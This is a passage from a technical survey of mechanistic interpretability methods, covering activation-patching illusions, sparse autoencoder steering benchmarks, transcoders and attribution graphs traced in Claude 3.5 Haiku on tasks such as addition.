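Patching along either axis alone would not have changed the output. Patching along the first axis gives (−1, 0), which produces the same output as (1, 0). Along the second axis, both activations are zero, so patching leaves the activation unchanged. The diagonal patch changes the output because it takes the difference between the inputs in the first coordinate and adds half of it to the second.

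In the published version of the same paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. They illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number. For an input $x$, its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third:

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third coordinate is the natural candidate for where the network stores $x$. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ instead turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5. Judging only by outputs, we would have equal reason to believe that the network stores $x$ along either direction.

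### The illusion in language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name and copy it. It found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads.

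The team searched for the signal in two places, the hidden neurons of that MLP and the residual stream just after layer 8. They used distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others had used to find the variables of the three-gate circuit. The method adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. Here the two prompts differed only in the order of the names, and the desired effect was to make the model prefer the repeated name.

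They measured success as the percentage by which the patch reduced the gap between the model's score for the right name and its score for the wrong one. At 0 per cent the gap is unchanged, and above 100 per cent the model on average scores the wrong name higher.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the gap | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part of it that can affect the stream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
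| MLP: all hidden neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Stream: the trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream: only the part that the copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream: the whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP layer doesn't pass on the order of the names in a normal run, because replacing all its hidden neurons, and with them everything the layer could contribute, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Patching only the MLP direction reduces the gap by nearly half, which makes the direction look like part of the mechanism, but most of this effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that later weights map to zero. In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects.

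Makelov and colleagues had further evidence for the direction in the stream. It clearly separated prompts with the two name orders, and the heads that produce the signal, in layers 7 and 8, write to it. According to the preprint, its cosine similarity with the direction the copying heads' attention is most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

They expect illusory directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. GPT-2's MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect on its output. Some combination of these dimensions will usually vary with the concept, since the MLP receives the stream as input. Some other combination of neurons will write the direction that the later component reads, even if that combination is never active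 in normal runs. The sum of the two combinations is an illusory direction. This argument is informal, but it fits their finding that, after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect than before.

The team repeated the experiment with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs from eight kinds of relation. For each pair, they trained a direction to change the model's answer, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often worked, but not when they used only the part of the direction that could affect the residual stream, or when they replaced the activations of all the MLP's neurons.

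Dormant directions may explain why one method of editing facts works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as other researchers had found. The method adds a matrix of the form $ab^{\mathsf T}$ to an MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch along one direction, there is an edit of this form with the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

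### A disagreement about the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are simply facts about how networks represent things. Earlier layers determine how activations vary with the input, and this variation can include dimensions that have no effect on later computation. A good direction may therefore have a component in those dimensions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises.)

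They show this with the network that copies a number. Removing the part of its third coordinate direction, (0, 0, 1), that the output weights map to zero leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the original effect. So the test meant to expose illusions also rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

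That figure depends on using the vector at its reduced length. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory diagonal, so the diagonal does better. If we first rescale the vectors to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both directions give the full 5. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions in this network. In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

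The reply also disputes the evidence from language models. The MLP direction flipped only about 4 per cent of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a percentage reduction can be large when little has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap in scores shrinks by about half, but the answer stays the same. In the experiments on facts, a direction trained on a single pair may only return the other example's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

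The criticism of the fact experiment seems right. The low number of flipped answers is less damaging, because several components usually contribute to a signal, and Makelov and colleagues note that three with this much effect would be enough to change the answer. Patching all the hidden neurons provides the strongest evidence that the MLP direction is misleading, and this test doesn't depend on dividing a direction into parts. Whether or not we call the result an illusion, the successful patch did not show that the MLP carries the signal.

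The two groups also agree on where the signal is. In Wu and colleagues' own search, patching in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70 per cent of answers, while patching in that layer's MLP flipped 4 per cent. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component at the same token can bypass the patch. They also recommend checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

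### Changes outside the normal range

Changing a direction may only show how the network would behave in a state that it never enters on real inputs, and a dormant direction is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose the value along another direction, $v$, lies between 0 and 3 on all real inputs, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 5)$. Raising $v$ to 10 changes the neuron's value from 0 to 5, although the neuron never responds to $v$ on those inputs.

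Steering often takes a network into such states. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise a latent by a multiple $s$ of the highest value that any latent has on the prompt:

$$\tilde a_i = a_i + s\,a_{\max}$$

With a moderate $s$, a latent connected with hair led a Gemma 2 model to write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. With a higher $s$, the model wrote "hair" over and over. The direction caused this repetition, but the repetition is poor evidence of what the direction does when the model is working normally.

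Comparing a latent's direction with random directions of the same length helps to rule out the possibility that the size of the push alone explains the effect. But this is an easy test to pass. In Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a dot product of only about 0.02 with a later neuron's weights, scaled to length 1. In the network that represents colours and shapes separately, the writing direction of the latent for blue squares has a dot product of 0.71 with the direction for blue. It would therefore affect a neuron that reads "blue" about 34 times as strongly as a typical random direction would, even though the network has no variable for blue squares. A larger effect than that of random directions shows that the latent has picked out something to which the network is sensitive, but not that the latent matches one of the network's variables.

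### Editing variables in a known task

A more demanding test is to change one variable and leave the others alone. This requires a task whose variables researchers already know. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) returned to the sentences about Mary and John and described them with three variables: the name the model should predict, the repeated name, and the order of the two names.

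For each value of each variable, they calculated a vector from labelled prompts. The vector for "the answer is John", for example, is the average activation on prompts where that is true minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{John}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{answer is John}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,a\,]$$

To change the answer from John to Mary, the researchers subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. They then ran the model and checked whether it predicted the same token as when they inserted the activation from a prompt that had Mary in that role. They used these labelled vectors as the standard for evaluating the SAEs.

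To match them, an SAE could remove one latent and add another. In one version of the test, the researchers chose whichever latents brought the activation closest to its target. In another, they chose the latents whose activity best matched the variable's old and new values. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, a dictionary with one latent for every combination of the three variables would do very well by replacing the entire activation, much as replacing a latent for blue squares with one for red circles would change both color and shape.

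Top-k SAEs and gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, did about as well as the labelled vectors, especially when the researchers could choose any latents. Ordinary SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty did clearly worse. The successful SAEs had been trained only on sentences of this one type, and ordinary SAEs trained on general text did worse still. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had concluded in a preprint of the paper that SAEs gave less control than labelled vectors, but they revised this after trying the newer types.

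The study also included a random control, an SAE whose writing directions stayed at their random starting values. It did significantly worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that fully trained SAEs were better at editing facts in Gemma than SAEs with frozen random directions. Training the directions therefore improved control in both cases. However, soft-frozen SAEs, whose directions had to stay fairly close to their random starting values, did about as well as fully trained ones in the Gemma test, so good editing doesn't require the particular directions that full training finds.

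This edit is better evidence than a successful push in one direction, because it has to produce a specific answer and there is independent evidence about the circuit. The evidence covers only sentences with a fixed template. It also depends on the researchers having chosen the right variables, which they could do only because others had already studied how GPT-2 performs the task.

### Steering against simple baselines

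Few latents belong to a circuit that anyone has traced. For the rest, researchers can at least test whether steering with a latent produces what its label suggests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

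For each concept, the researchers steered the model while it answered ten ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the final score zero. A model that only repeats the word "hair" therefore scores zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to calculate the score.

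The table gives scores for the larger model. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, who later ran the same benchmark.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
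| SAE latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latent, selected by its effect on the output | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The difference between averages is a very simple method. It takes the average activation on 72 texts with the concept and subtracts the average on 72 texts without it. This direction steered better than the SAE latent at both layers. Wu and colleagues also found that SAEs were not competitive at detecting whether a text contained the concept.

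These results are evidence against SAEs as a tool for steering, but much weaker evidence about whether a latent is a variable in the network. A latent that steers poorly may be a variable with the wrong label, or its normal role may be something other than making the model write about the concept. A better score also doesn't show that the difference between averages is a variable, since prompting scores higher than every direction in the table without identifying any direction.

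### Latents that track the input and latents that affect the output

Arad and colleagues tested whether one reason for the poor results is that many latents describe what the model has just read rather than what it is about to write. To find the tokens that a latent's writing direction favours, they multiplied the direction by the matrix that the model uses to score tokens and took the top 20. They then gave each latent two scores.

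The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that also appear in this list of 20. To calculate the output score, they steer strongly, with $s = 10$, on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

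minus the same quantity without steering.

Input and output scores were computed for 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in between tended to score low on both, and few latents in any layer scored high on both. For example, the latent for "hair", at layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, while a latent for the word "primary", at layer 8, had an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005.

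Selecting latents by output score made steering more successful. Before selection, a text of up to 20 generated tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random groups of the same size made no significant difference. Some of the improvement is to be expected, because the same 20 listed tokens are used both to select latents and to measure success.

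AxBench is a fairer test because its judge looks for the concept rather than particular tokens. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this is relative to Wu and colleagues' figures. Arad and colleagues' own results were already higher than those figures before selection, so selection accounts for only part of the difference. The averages after selection also cover only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods were evaluated on all 500.

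A latent can have a low output score even if the network uses it. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with the latent for "primary", the model repeated "school" many times. They count this as a failure to steer the text in a meaningful way, but "school" is a sensible continuation if later layers use the latent as a signal that the current word is "primary". The latent may therefore be a variable that the network uses, although it is useless for making the model write about a topic.

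### Describing latents by their effects

If a latent's activity and its effects can differ this much, a description based on one may be wrong about the other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two ways to describe a latent from its effect on the output. It tests whether each description predicts which inputs activate the latent and whether it predicts what happens when researchers change the latent. The usual method describes a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly. Combining this method with the two new ones gave the best results on both tests.

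Descriptions based on outputs were often more abstract versions of those based on inputs. In some cases, the two together suggested a meaning that neither had alone. For example, a latent could respond to questions about a subject and also make the model more likely to refuse. Explaining what that latent contributes would require both descriptions.

Such a description covers more of a latent's role, but it still only summarizes what goes in and what comes out. In the number-copying network, a description of the diagonal based on its effects would be excellent, since patching along the diagonal changes the output to exactly the right number.

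### Steering results from 2026

Later work has also found that the choice of latents matters. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench. They used labelled data to select and label latents, and SAEs then came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA. This result supports the view that poor labels caused some of the original failure. But using labelled data gives up part of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they find directions without it.

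Researchers often choose latents for steering by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) tested this approach across several tasks and steering methods and found that the latents with the highest correlations were not the best set for steering. Latents whose representations resembled the direction of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, and the paper suggests adding these neighbours to the selection. We would expect this result if a dictionary had split one concept among several latents. But it is weak evidence about the network's units, because adding two vectors that point in similar directions will usually have similar effects whether or not either is a variable.

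Jørgensen and Hansen also report evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering with interpretable latents, in contrast to an earlier study. If denser dictionaries work just as well for steering, then successfully steering with a latent doesn't particularly support the idea that the network's own variables are sparse.

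## Do a direction's connections show what it is for?

A description of when a latent is active depends only on the network up to the SAE's layer, and when we intervene on a latent, we usually measure only the network's output. The weights through which later components respond to the latent lie between that layer and the output. If we know which components could set a latent's value and which could respond to it, we may be able to work out its function more directly.

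### Multiplying a latent by the network's weights

The simplest version of this approach needs no text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplies each latent's two vectors by weights from the network itself.

A language model starts by replacing each input token $t$ with a vector $e_t$, its embedding. At the end it scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation with another vector, the unembedding $u_t$. This score is the token's logit. For a latent with reading vector $r_i$ and writing vector $d_i$, Liu and Deng calculate

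$$\text{input score} = r_i \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{output score} = N(d_i)\cdot u_t$$

where $N$ is the normalisation that the model applies before the unembedding. A token with a high input score tends to activate the latent. When the latent is active, it raises the logits of tokens with high output scores, provided that its contribution reaches the last layer more or less unchanged.

At layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the tokens with the highest output scores for one latent include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". For another latent, the top tokens are forms of "your" in several languages. Liu and Deng count such latents automatically by checking that the ten highest-scoring tokens have both similar spellings and similar embeddings, and that a few tokens stand out clearly from the rest of the top 100.

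On average across layers, 24 per cent of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B passed this test on their output scores. The share was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. Gemma uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so a latent that reads and writes along a token's vector will seem both to recognise the token and to predict it. The early peak therefore doesn't mean that these latents predict the next token.

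The pattern is clearer in Llama-3.1-8B because it has separate vectors for the two jobs. Almost no latents in the early layers had passing output scores, but more than half did in the last layer. Input scores showed the opposite trend, with many latents passing in the early layers and hardly any after the first third of the network. Arad and colleagues found a similar shift in Gemma from latents that track the input to latents that affect the output.

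### Where the cut-offs come from

The three measures vary smoothly across latents, with no gap between coherent and incoherent lists of tokens. After inspecting latents by hand, Liu and Deng set the cut-off for each measure at its median in one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. They used the same cut-offs for all other layers.

Half the latents in that layer therefore pass each criterion. The share passing all three would be 12.5 per cent if the criteria were unrelated and 50 per cent if they always agreed. The figure of about a quarter thus depends partly on how strict the researchers chose to be. When they moved the cut-offs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, the average share in both Gemma models fell from about 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. The pattern across layers hardly changed, so it is a more reliable finding than the share itself.

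Liu and Deng also tested whether these latents affect the output. They took up to 100 latents that passed from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama, and ran the model on the text that activated each latent most strongly. They then removed each latent's contribution and measured the change in the logit of that latent's highest-scoring token. For comparison, they removed a latent that failed all three criteria, was active at the same position and had a writing vector of similar length.

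The passing latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. Removing it typically changed the logit by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for the other latent. If the other logits stay the same, a change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of more than 1,000.

This confirms that the output scores predict real effects, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two groups. The researchers measured both effects on the passing latent's best token, and there was no particular reason to expect the other latent to affect that token. They also matched the lengths of the writing vectors but not the latents' values. The passing latent was at its peak, while the other only had to be active, so the removed contributions may have differed greatly in size.

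If a latent fails the test, we learn little about its function, because we can't tell from a list of tokens which of several explanations is right. The latent may supply information to an MLP or an attention head in a later layer, or adjust the model's confidence, as one pair of dense latents does. It may also be one piece of a variable that the SAE has split badly, or have no function.

### Latents that direct attention

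Liu and Deng examine one of these alternatives, attention in the next layer. An attention head computes two vectors for each token, a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much attention the first token pays to the second. Because both vectors come from the residual stream, a latent can change what its token attends to and how much attention its token receives. For latents $i$ and $j$ and a head with query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the score is

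$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q N(d_i))\cdot(W_K N(d_j))}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query or key, and $N$ is now the normalisation before the attention layer. A softmax, which turns scores into shares that sum to 1, then gives the share of attention that latent $i$ would pay to each latent in the dictionary.

Liu and Deng call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of its attention would go to ten latents. Specialists make up 40 per cent of latents in Gemma-2-2B, 54 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 10 per cent in Llama. A key hub is a latent that would receive, on average, over 25 per cent of the attention of the ten latents that attend to it most. Hubs make up about 3, 6 and 1 per cent of latents in the same three models, respectively.

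These percentages also depend on the cut-offs, and a latent can qualify through any head in the layer. The calculation compares each latent with every other latent in the dictionary, though few of them are active in any real text. Some of the latents it connects to most strongly may never be active alongside it.

Removing a query specialist changed attention in the predicted head more than removing a matched latent did in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs. For key hubs, the figure was 88 to 98 per cent. Removing a hub typically changed the average attention from later tokens by only about 0.001. With 60 later tokens, that adds up to the same change as one token moving 6 per cent of its attention. As in the token experiment, the researchers did not match the latents' values.

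In Gemma, the share of specialists rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama, which doesn't alternate this way, lacks the pattern. Gemma's latents with incoherent token lists also tended to have stronger attention scores than those with coherent lists, although the two groups overlapped heavily. At least some latents whose token lists look meaningless probably help direct attention.

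However, a latent can connect to a later component without being one of the network's variables. In the parcel network, the guitar latent has connections of 1.5 and 2.5 to the two neurons, although neither neuron uses the latent's value separately. Comparing all the connections reveals more, since the product latents need eight connections and separate latents for weight and length need only two.

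### Training on the network's output

Liu and Deng study the connections of latents that an ordinary SAE has already learned. One could instead use the rest of the network during training. In an end-to-end SAE, the reconstruction replaces the original activation and passes through the later layers, whose weights stay fixed. The training loss compares the resulting prediction $\hat y$ with the original prediction $y$:

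$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\sum_i f_i(x)$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The second term is the usual L1 penalty, with weight $\phi$. This loss does not require the SAE to reconstruct its input activation.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared such SAEs with ordinary ones on GPT-2 small. The table shows three dictionaries for layer 6 that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts. The model's normal next-token loss is 3.139.

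| Training | Active per token | Latents in use | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on the output alone needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE. This is good evidence that ordinary SAEs use many of their latents for details that have little effect on the network's predictions. A larger ordinary dictionary or more training data did not noticeably reduce the gap.

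Matching the output can introduce a different error, though. In the parcel network, an umbrella has the activation (1, 9), and its charge of 1 comes from the length neuron. An SAE trained only on the charge could reconstruct this activation as (6, 0). The charge would still be 1, but it would come from the weight neuron.

Braun and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. When they inserted an SAE trained only on the output, the activations after it differed from the original ones much more than with an ordinary SAE, even though the predictions were about equally good. Two such SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different latents. There are apparently many ways to produce nearly the same predictions, and the loss doesn't favor the one the network uses.

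They therefore added a term for the later layers. If the SAE replaces activations at layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers, the extra term is

$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

where $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the activation after the replacement, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight. The umbrella's false reconstruction would now increase the loss, because the values of the two later neurons change from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

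In GPT-2, this term brought the later activations about as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE did and made the latents much more consistent across seeds. It kept most of the reduction in active latents, and automatic descriptions of the latents scored at least as well as those for ordinary SAEs. Training either type of end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary SAE.

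The extra term does not remove the preference for combinations. Suppose an SAE for the parcel network reconstructs (5, 8) when no latent is active, which gives a charge of zero. If it has one latent for weight above 5 and another for length above 8, a mug activates neither, an umbrella or a dumbbell activates one, and a guitar activates both, so the average is 1 active latent per parcel. If it instead has separate latents for umbrellas, dumbbells and guitars, the average falls to 0.75, and the SAE still reconstructs both neurons exactly. Training on later layers has made the mug latent unnecessary, but a sparsity penalty still favours the guitar latent.

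### From a layer's contents to what it does

An SAE reconstructs activations at one place, so its latents describe what a layer contains. A transcoder instead predicts the output of an MLP from its input:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each latent's reading vector applies to the activation before the MLP, and its writing vector is part of what the MLP adds to the residual stream. The latents therefore replace the neurons' calculation with a sparse approximation. A related method, the crosscoder, learns one set of latents for several layers.

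An SAE trained on the three neurons of the layer that computes $x^2$ learns directions that the next layer doesn't use. A transcoder has to predict only the layer's result, so it doesn't need to represent those directions. But it can still divide the result into too many latents. Suppose that a top-k transcoder has the three latents below, keeps only the largest value and treats negative values as zero.

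| $x$ | $2x-1$ | $4x-4$ | $6x-9$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The output is exactly right, and at most one latent is active at a time. All three latents write along the direction that the next layer uses, which is an improvement on the SAE. But there are separate latents for "$x$ is 1", "$x$ is 2" and "$x$ is 3", even though later layers use the single variable $x^2$.

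### Connections between latents in different layers

With a transcoder for every layer, we can calculate how strongly one latent contributes to another. An earlier latent adds its writing vector to the residual stream, and a later one takes the dot product of the stream with its reading vector. The strength of the connection is the dot product of the earlier latent's writing vector and the later latent's reading vector.

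Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent can write to the outputs of all the MLPs from its own layer upwards. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ is the prediction of that layer's MLP output, then

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

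The training loss adds up the squared errors over all layers and penalises active latents. A latent $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ now has several writing vectors, so its direct connection to a latent $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot r_t$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$.

These connections are the same for every input, but they can be misleading as a map of the network. With millions of latents in one residual stream, almost every pair has a nonzero dot product. If two latents are never active on the same text, even a strong connection between them has no effect. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes names of games, many led to latents with no clear relation to games.

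One remedy is to use records of which latents are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each connection by the source latent's average value, giving more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

For example, suppose two latents each have a connection of 0.5 to the same target. One has a value of 2 whenever the target is active, so its adjusted connection is 1. The other is never active when the target is, so its adjusted connection is zero.

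The adjusted list for games was much easier to interpret, but some extremely weak connections moved near the top because their latents were often active together. The method also handles inhibition poorly, since a latent that suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time as it. The connections are therefore informative mainly when combined with activity data, which the purely weight-based approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

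### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues usually trace one answer to one prompt rather than mapping the whole network. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, including how strongly each token attends to the others. They then build a substitute for this prompt that replaces the MLPs with transcoder latents and reuses the recorded attention and normalisation scaling factors. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed, so the substitute has exactly the same output as the original.

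With attention and scaling fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. The contribution from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the value of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every path between them that doesn't pass through another latent. These paths include the direct connection through the residual stream and any route by which attention heads copy information from one token to another.

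The graph has a node for each active latent, input token, error term and likely output token, and an arrow for each contribution. Suppose a latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 1 and receives a total input of 2, including 1.2 from one arrow. Removing that arrow would reduce the input to 0.8, below the threshold, and switch the latent off. The graph describes the sum exactly, but researchers still need to intervene to see what happens when part of it changes.

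Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues keep the arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. They then group nodes by hand. In one graph, the group for Michael Jordan included latents for other celebrities and one that was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Grouping can make a graph readable, but it depends on judgement about which similarities matter for the prompt.

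### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because we can list every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and built a graph for the answer, 95. To label the latents, they plotted each one's value for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots show every case in this range where a latent is active, which is much better evidence for a label than a few examples that activate it strongly.

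The graph contains several parallel paths. On one, latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent for that pair of digits, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. On another, latents for the approximate sizes of the numbers activate latents for a sum of around 92. The latents for the last digit and the approximate sum together activate latents for sums ending in 95, and the model answers "95".

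The latent for the pair of digits is there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a single latent reads the two numbers separately and adds their effects, so that its input is $p(a,b) = g(a) + h(b) + c$. Then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

If the latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. This means the latent is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. A latent for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate step, which the pair latents provide. This restriction applies to the model's own neurons as well as to the transcoder's latents.

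To test the graph, the researchers set groups of latents in the original model to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the latents for "ends in 6", the later latents on the last-digit path became less active, but those for the approximate sum barely changed. The model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if the size stayed the same and the last digit came from 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for approximate size weakened the approximate-sum path and left the last-digit path unchanged.

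By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Latent values are never negative, so reversing one also takes it outside its normal range. Still, the graph predicted which intermediate latents would change and which would not. This is much stronger evidence than a change in the answer alone, which many different mechanisms could produce.

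*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in various other contexts. Each graph covers only one prompt, so a general claim about how the model does a task requires further evidence. Ameisen and colleagues gathered such evidence for addition by examining the connections among latents that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Most of these connections made sense, and the same kinds of latent appeared throughout.

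### How closely the substitute follows the network

A graph can match the original output exactly only because of its error terms. Without them, the predictions are much less accurate. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model left about 11.5 per cent of the MLP outputs unexplained, with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 21.7 per cent was unexplained, with 235 latents active per token.

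When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the largest transcoder, without error terms or fixed attention, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50 per cent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which made the test harder than one on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

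A graph also can't show where its error terms come from, because they have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. It can show only that an error contributed to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this matters in two ways. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from something other than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 but the replacement score was only 0.61, because small gaps add up over several steps.

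Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also leaves out how latents affect which words an attention head copies from. If a latent makes a head copy information from "Paris" instead of "London", the graph has arrows for the copied information but none for the latent's effect on that selection.

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its graph shows clear paths to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but little influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which their graph can't represent. Their interventions also keep attention fixed, so they can't show whether the missing effect is important. Liu and Deng's attention scores address part of this problem, but they cover only one layer at a time and don't trace a particular answer.

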